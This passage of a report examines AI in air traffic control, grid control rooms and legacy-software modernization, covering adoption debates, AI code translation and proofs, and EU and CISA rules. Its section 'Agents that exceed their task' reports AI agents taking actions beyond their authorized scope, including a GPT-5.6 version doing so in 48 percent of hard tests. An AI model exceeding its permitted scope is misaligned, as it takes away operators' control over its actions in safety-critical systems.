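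The project's stated goal is a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live traffic data and proposes instructions that nobody follows. Researchers could compare its choices with those of the controllers on duty. A shadow trial would expose the agent to situations that the simulation's designers had not thought of, such as the duplicate waypoint that stopped NATS's flight plan software in 2023. But because the aircraft follow the human controller's instructions, the trial can't show whether the agent could have recovered from its own mistakes.

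Bluebird's published results come from simulation, so the project has no record yet of operational failures or of controllers losing skills. Its test methods are better documented publicly than those of SMART, which already affects real flights. This is partly because universities need to publish and the FAA doesn't.

### AI in grid control rooms

Grid operators mostly use AI to forecast. Britain's NESO can't directly meter most rooftop solar panels, so their output looks to the control room like a drop in demand, and passing clouds can look like a sudden rise. To predict solar output, NESO uses forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a nonprofit whose model learns from weather forecasts and satellite images of clouds. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, uses neural networks, among other methods, to predict demand over the next few hours and days.

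These forecasts are advisory, though people act on them less visibly than on warnings. A controller who sees a forecast of high evening demand may start another power station in the afternoon. Control rooms have used computer forecasts for decades, so AI here mainly replaces older statistical methods.

Other tools deal with documents. In 2025 California ISO, which runs most of that state's grid, arranged to pilot Genie, a program from the software company OATI. In its headline, MIT Technology Review wrote that California would "manage power outages with AI". These are mainly planned outages, when a company takes a line or a generator out of service for maintenance. Engineers have to read large numbers of reports about them, and Genie searches and summarizes the reports. The same year, PJM began working with Google on AI to help process applications from new power plants to connect to its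 grid. That work happens months or years before a plant produces power, so there is plenty of time to correct errors.

Closed-loop AI is more common among the companies that trade on the grid. Tesla's Autobidder forecasts prices, submits offers to the power market and operates large batteries, including one at Hornsdale in South Australia. The market operator still decides which offers to accept, and conventional protection equipment can disconnect the battery. Engineers put similar limits around learned components elsewhere. These limits work best against problems with a single battery. If many owners used similar software, their batteries might all respond to the same wrong price forecast while each stayed within its own limits.

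In 2024, NERC published a nonbinding white paper on AI in real-time operations. The paper treats AI as an aid to qualified operators, who remain responsible for the grid, and warns about poor data, recommendations nobody can explain and operators who rely on the tools too much. This fits what Anderson and colleagues found the same year, when they saw few if any AI tools for contingency analysis in control rooms. So far, conventional software and people handle the tasks closest to switching equipment.

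Electricity demand forecasts are much easier to verify than the other tools described here, such as AI-written hospital notes, which have no comparable automatic check. By evening, the grid operator knows how much power people used that afternoon. Forecasting every half hour gives the operator 17,520 comparisons a year without a special study, so it will soon see the errors grow if a model starts to drift.

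But the count overstates the evidence about rare days. Neighboring half hours have similar weather, and a year of data may include only one or two severe ice storms. Errors are most dangerous on those days because spare capacity is low. A better average forecast could even make the grid more fragile. Operators pay to keep power stations in reserve to cover forecast errors. If the average error falls by a third and an operator cuts the reserve by a third, the grid will be less prepared for a large error unless large errors have shrunk too. Operators should therefore base reserves on the worst errors, not the average.

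No public inquiry has traced a blackout to an AI tool in a control room. This is only mildly reassuring, because blackouts are rare and most of the tools do not directly control grid equipment. NERC's counts of control-room system outages would not reveal much either, because an AI tool is more likely to produce wrong output than to stop running. It would be more useful to count large forecast errors separately and record whether the operator noticed that the forecast looked implausible.

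No one appears to have published measurements of whether AI has changed grid operators' own skills. An experienced operator may know that demand falls when a big football match starts and jumps at halftime, and may distrust a forecast that leaves this out. New operators might not learn such things if the forecast is usually right. Utilities already train operators for emergencies on simulators, so they could test for this cheaply by including a few exercises with a wrong forecast and recording how long operators take to question it.

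## Arguments over whether AI will repeat the pattern

AI tools are too new to control rooms and hospitals to show whether they will repeat the older programs' pattern, so people argue from the past. Some expect the same delays because the same institutions are in charge. Others think AI removes a main cause of delay by making software cheap. Others think the replacement programs are the wrong comparison because most AI tools replace nothing. Still others expect AI to fail in ways the older programs never did.

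### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that change will be slow because AI affects the world only after companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organizations change how they work. A better model does little to speed up those steps. Their historical example is electric power, which brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

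Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors have serious consequences, because developers can't let a system learn there by making mistakes. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and feedback, but this took more than two decades because developers had to limit each expansion onto real roads for safety. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they use air traffic control as an example of an institution stuck with old technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

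The FAA's history partly supports them. The agency took years to decide what should replace controllers' paper strips, and faster programming would not have sped up that decision. But the code also caused delays, because ERAM attached one aircraft's flight data to another and such faults took years to sort out. Some of the delay was useful, because controllers found those faults while they could still go back to the older system, Host.

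The evidence that hospitals and agencies adopt AI slowly is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Epic's sepsis model as a reason for caution, but hospitals adopted that model before outsiders had tested it. The example supports slow adoption where errors can do serious harm, but it doesn't show that adoption is slow in practice. The FAA deployed SMART to all 22 en route centers within about five months of the contract. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people don't necessarily change how they work when a tool becomes available, and SMART had helped reroute few flights by then.

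The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that AI takes years to come into wide use. AI that matches doctors' accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely. Coding assistants spread among programmers within one to four years of release. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades, but their estimate includes the full reorganization of work, so both estimates could be right.

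Slow approval can also lead staff to use AI tools their employers have not approved. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people who work in critical infrastructure. One said that an organization with five-year planning cycles is "not nimble enough" to use an emerging technology, and another described opportunities lost to four-year regulatory cycles. Some staff used unapproved AI tools. Interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that an organization's official pace may be a poor guide to how much its staff already rely on AI.

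*AI is not normal technology* raises a broader objection, that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will learn to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to do this. Their answer is fairly strong for critical infrastructure. A more capable AI might write an air traffic system in a day, but the FAA would still need to train controllers, and anyone claiming that failures are very rare would still need a long record of use or other strong evidence.

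Slowness does not guarantee safety, though. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with the organizations behind the *Challenger* explosion, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It concludes that an organization can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. All three cases are disasters, so the comparison can't show how often organizations with the same habits avoid one.

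### Cheap software

Programmers' time was a bottleneck in many of the older programs. NATS, for example, kept a feature it didn't want because removing it would have taken too much work. If AI can write, translate and check code with little human work, agencies could fix such faults instead of leaving them in place.

They could also replace code that few people still understand. GAO reviewed 69 legacy systems across the US government, and eight of the 11 it found most in need of modernization use outdated languages. The Treasury's two systems among the 11 run on assembly language and COBOL, a business language from 1959, and fewer and fewer people can maintain such code.

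AI can now translate much of this code, but not all of it. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests whether models can rewrite working programs in another language. On October 29 the top model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 69.83 percent. Vals AI has since revised the tests, so faulty tests may explain part of the shortfall. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models mostly passed the company's own COBOL tests. Smith considers translation only half the job, because the new program must also keep the old one's business rules, numerical precision and behavior in daily use.

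*SEDCoT* (2026) notes that conventional tools such as GnuCOBOL can already translate COBOL into a mainstream language without AI. But an agency that plans to maintain the new program needs code its staff can read, and AI is better at producing it. AI translates COBOL less reliably than it translates between mainstream languages, however, so *SEDCoT* generates test cases and uses the failures to repair the translation.

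Someone still has to check whether the old and new programs do the same thing. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) calls a mathematical proof of this ideal. The alternative is to run both programs and compare their outputs, but experts have to do a lot of work to create and maintain those tests. Agencies are short of people who know the old systems, so easier translation may move the bottleneck to them.

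Governments have published few measured results. In *Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate Advances Code Modernization with AI*, Stanley describes a US Air Force project that used AI to translate code from COBOL and another old language into Java. The first translation could be "incoherent", and the team also used AI to reconstruct lost records of what the old code was supposed to do. Stanley, the team's chief technology officer, calls the project a success but gives no error rate, cost or completion date.

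IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) reports that a Croatian government provider used IBM's assistant to document programs from the early 1990s ten times as fast as before, and that operators judged the results 100 percent accurate. IBM sells the assistant, and the figures cover documentation, not a replacement system in service. The result is still promising, because much of what legacy software does was never written into a specification.

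Modernizing too quickly can also be dangerous. In April 2025, House Democrats asked for an investigation into the US Social Security Administration's plans to overhaul the software that pays more than 70 million people. According to a whistleblower, the agency planned to replace its COBOL code within weeks or months (Insurance Journal, 2025). Even if AI could translate the code that quickly, running the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks would not test calculations that the agency makes once a year.

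### Proofs written by AI

The results are stronger for mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. The AI then proved that compressing and decompressing any data returns the original:

decompress(compress(data)) = data, for data smaller than 1,024³ bytes

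The proof covers every compression level and every possible input up to that size, about a gigabyte.

*Who Watches the Watchers* describes a researcher's attempt to break the verified library with Claude. The researcher first removed the theorems so that Claude wouldn't give up because the code had been proved correct. Claude ran 16 programs in parallel overnight, feeding the library altered and malformed files more than 105 million times. Bowne and Spindler (2026) report in *Formally Verified Code* that Claude found two bugs, both outside the part the proof covered.

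AI has also made proofs much faster to write. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey, of the National University of Singapore, used AI to verify a safety checker for the programming language Move. The work took 39,000 lines and 27 working days, about four to five times as fast as the five to six months estimated without AI. Nobody did the work by hand to test that estimate, and people still had to supply the new proof strategies.

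*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a researcher used AI to write a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in roughly 96 hours. A similar proof had taken the same researcher several months by hand.

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that AI agents produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

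A proof's usefulness depends on the statement it proves. For example, two programs that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the equation for zlib, though they would compress nothing. The equation also doesn't guarantee that the new library can read files made by other software. That is an integration requirement and needs a separate proof or test.

Proving that software matches its design could have helped prevent some past failures but not others. NATS's design required its software to handle duplicate waypoint names, and an attempt to prove that it did should have exposed the missing code. In Spokane, a proof could have confirmed that the software sent unmatched orders to the holding list as designed, but patients would still have missed their appointments.

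Proofs help less with learned models because there is no full specification to check them against. Engineers can prove that a guard around a model blocks any command outside fixed limits, but a command within those limits can still be wrong.

### How much cheap software would save

Even free software would leave most of the bill. If software accounts for a share s of a program's cost and AI makes it k times cheaper, then:

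saving = s × (1 − 1/k)

By March 2025, Oracle's contract accounted for 42 percent of the money VA had committed to its new record system. If AI made the contract cost a tenth as much, the whole program would cost 38 percent less. This probably overstates the direct saving, because the contract pays for more than programming. But AI could also reduce other costs, such as preparing training materials.

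Nor would translating VistA into a modern language have given VA a record shared with the military.

Cheap software may be most valuable where agencies previously did without it. For example, AI could reduce the cost that discouraged NATS from using a backup flight-plan program that differed from the main one, although two programs written by the same model might contain the same mistake.

### Adding AI beside the old system

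Most of the disasters in the older programs involved replacing something that people depended on. An AI tool that only reads data and offers advice doesn't have to replace anything. SMART doesn't connect to ERAM, and a hospital that dislikes its AI scribe can go back to typing. On this view, a forecast for AI based on the Advanced Automation System is far too pessimistic.

The argument is convincing when a tool is new, but weakens as people come to depend on the tool. Even a tool that only reads data needs the old system to keep sending that data in the same format. Engineers who change the old system must check every tool that uses its data, and anyone who replaces it has more connections to rebuild. Britain's old dispatch software became entangled with its failed replacement in this way.

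Acting on a model's warnings can also change the data used to retrain it. If a model warns that a line will overload and an operator reroutes the power in time, the records will show a warning and no overload, which looks like a false alarm. Engineers who retrain the model on those records without noting what the operator did may teach it to stop giving useful warnings.

Staffing may matter most. Suppose a tool lets each of ten planners handle 25 percent more work, so a manager reduces the team to eight:

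8 × 1.25 = 10

If the tool fails, the eight planners can handle only 80 percent of the usual work. The control room can still switch the tool off, but doing so now means delaying traffic. Losing an unapproved tool is worse, because managers can't plan for the loss of something they don't know their staff are using.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes asking whether an AI tool makes an institution better or worse at correcting errors. Reviewers would check, for example, whether staff can trace and override the tool's output and learn from near misses. The paper is a perspective piece and reports no measurements. VA's chat tools illustrate the concern, since staff had no standard way to report the tools' mistakes.

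A control room could test whether a tool is still optional by switching it off for one shift every few months, including some busy shifts. If managers consider this too risky, the tool is no longer optional, and it has become fair to compare it to the replacement programs.

### Agents that exceed their task

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or sending commands. When conventional software can't complete a task, it usually stops or gives a wrong result. An agent may instead look for another way to finish, including one that nobody authorized.

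OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* states that the model went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. OpenAI later built a harder test with tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete within the permitted scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a version of GPT-5.6 exceeded that scope in 48 percent of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

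This is a large improvement, and it suggests developers can reduce the problem. But even no failures in 300 cases would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and only for similar tasks. The increase between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 also means a utility can't assume each new version will behave better than the last.

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated tests of its models to real systems. An ordinary integration error can therefore give an agent access that nobody intended.

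People also push ahead when they should stop, as the technician in El Dorado did. Organizations guard against this by limiting what one person can do alone, and they can restrict an AI agent's permissions in the same way. But those restrictions depend on secure software, and GAO found that seven of the 11 legacy systems most in need of modernization had known security vulnerabilities. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 could find security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on well-defended targets by itself. That limit may not apply to old infrastructure, which is often not well defended.

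The risk may first reach control rooms through maintenance. An AI agent that translates or repairs control software needs access to the code and perhaps the tests, even if it never operates the equipment. Organizations will grant such access more often as AI makes this work cheaper.

### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies on AI in operational technology has four principles. Operators should understand AI's particular risks, consider whether they need AI, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. The agencies suggest checking whether an established tool would do the job before choosing a more complex AI system.

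They illustrate this with a fictional model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The model counts as successful if it reduces downtime by 25 percent, cuts maintenance costs by 15 percent, and improves equipment effectiveness by 10 percent. The only risk they mention is replacing equipment too early. They don't mention that the model could miss a failure and lead staff to skip an inspection they would otherwise have made, which is the error experiments on automation would predict.

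The agencies hold people ultimately responsible for physical safety. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They recommend setting limits that bring in a person when readings become unsafe, and training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. These checks are more useful than reminders to stay alert, because they give staff independent evidence.

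The agencies are too optimistic about skills. They say human oversight also keeps people trained for emergencies. The pilots in Casner's study had supervised a flight computer for years, but most made significant navigation errors without it. The agencies tell operators to maintain their skills, but not how often to practice or how to measure whether the practice works.

They want operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to ordinary automation or manual control, and to include AI failures in emergency plans. They also prefer designs that send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control network. Much of this advice would have helped in earlier failures, but it has gaps.

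| Past failure | Relevant advice | What the advice leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's alarms stopped without warning | Monitor the AI's inputs and outputs | A regular check that a silent tool is still working |
| PSEG's older software also failed stress tests | Keep a way back to ordinary automation or manual work | Proof that the fallback can handle a peak load |
| VA's new system sent wrong drug numbers | Test how the AI works with other systems | A check that data is still correct where someone uses it |
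| NATS's rewritten software lacked an earlier safety check | Validate models before deployment | How much evidence from the old version still counts |
| The Advanced Automation System ran late and over budget | Consider cost and complexity first | A way to forecast overruns and delays |

The guidance is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires.

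### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties, but lawmakers have postponed those most relevant to critical infrastructure. The Act came into force in August 2024 and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" AI. *EU AI Omnibus* lists critical infrastructure among the affected uses. Under the 2024 text, the critical infrastructure category covers safety components in electricity, gas, heating and water supply, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. Air traffic control is not listed, and EASA is developing its own rules for aviation.

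The high-risk rules require risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. They also require providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, though the experiments suggest that awareness alone may not help much.

These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date for critical infrastructure to December 2, 2027. The regulation took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk AI embedded in products, a group that included medical devices under the 2024 text.

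Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. That is sensible, since a company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement nobody has defined in detail. But it is also an example of the institutional delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, here slowing the safeguards rather than the technology. A European utility that installs a high-risk AI tool in December 2026 could use it for almost a year before the requirements apply.
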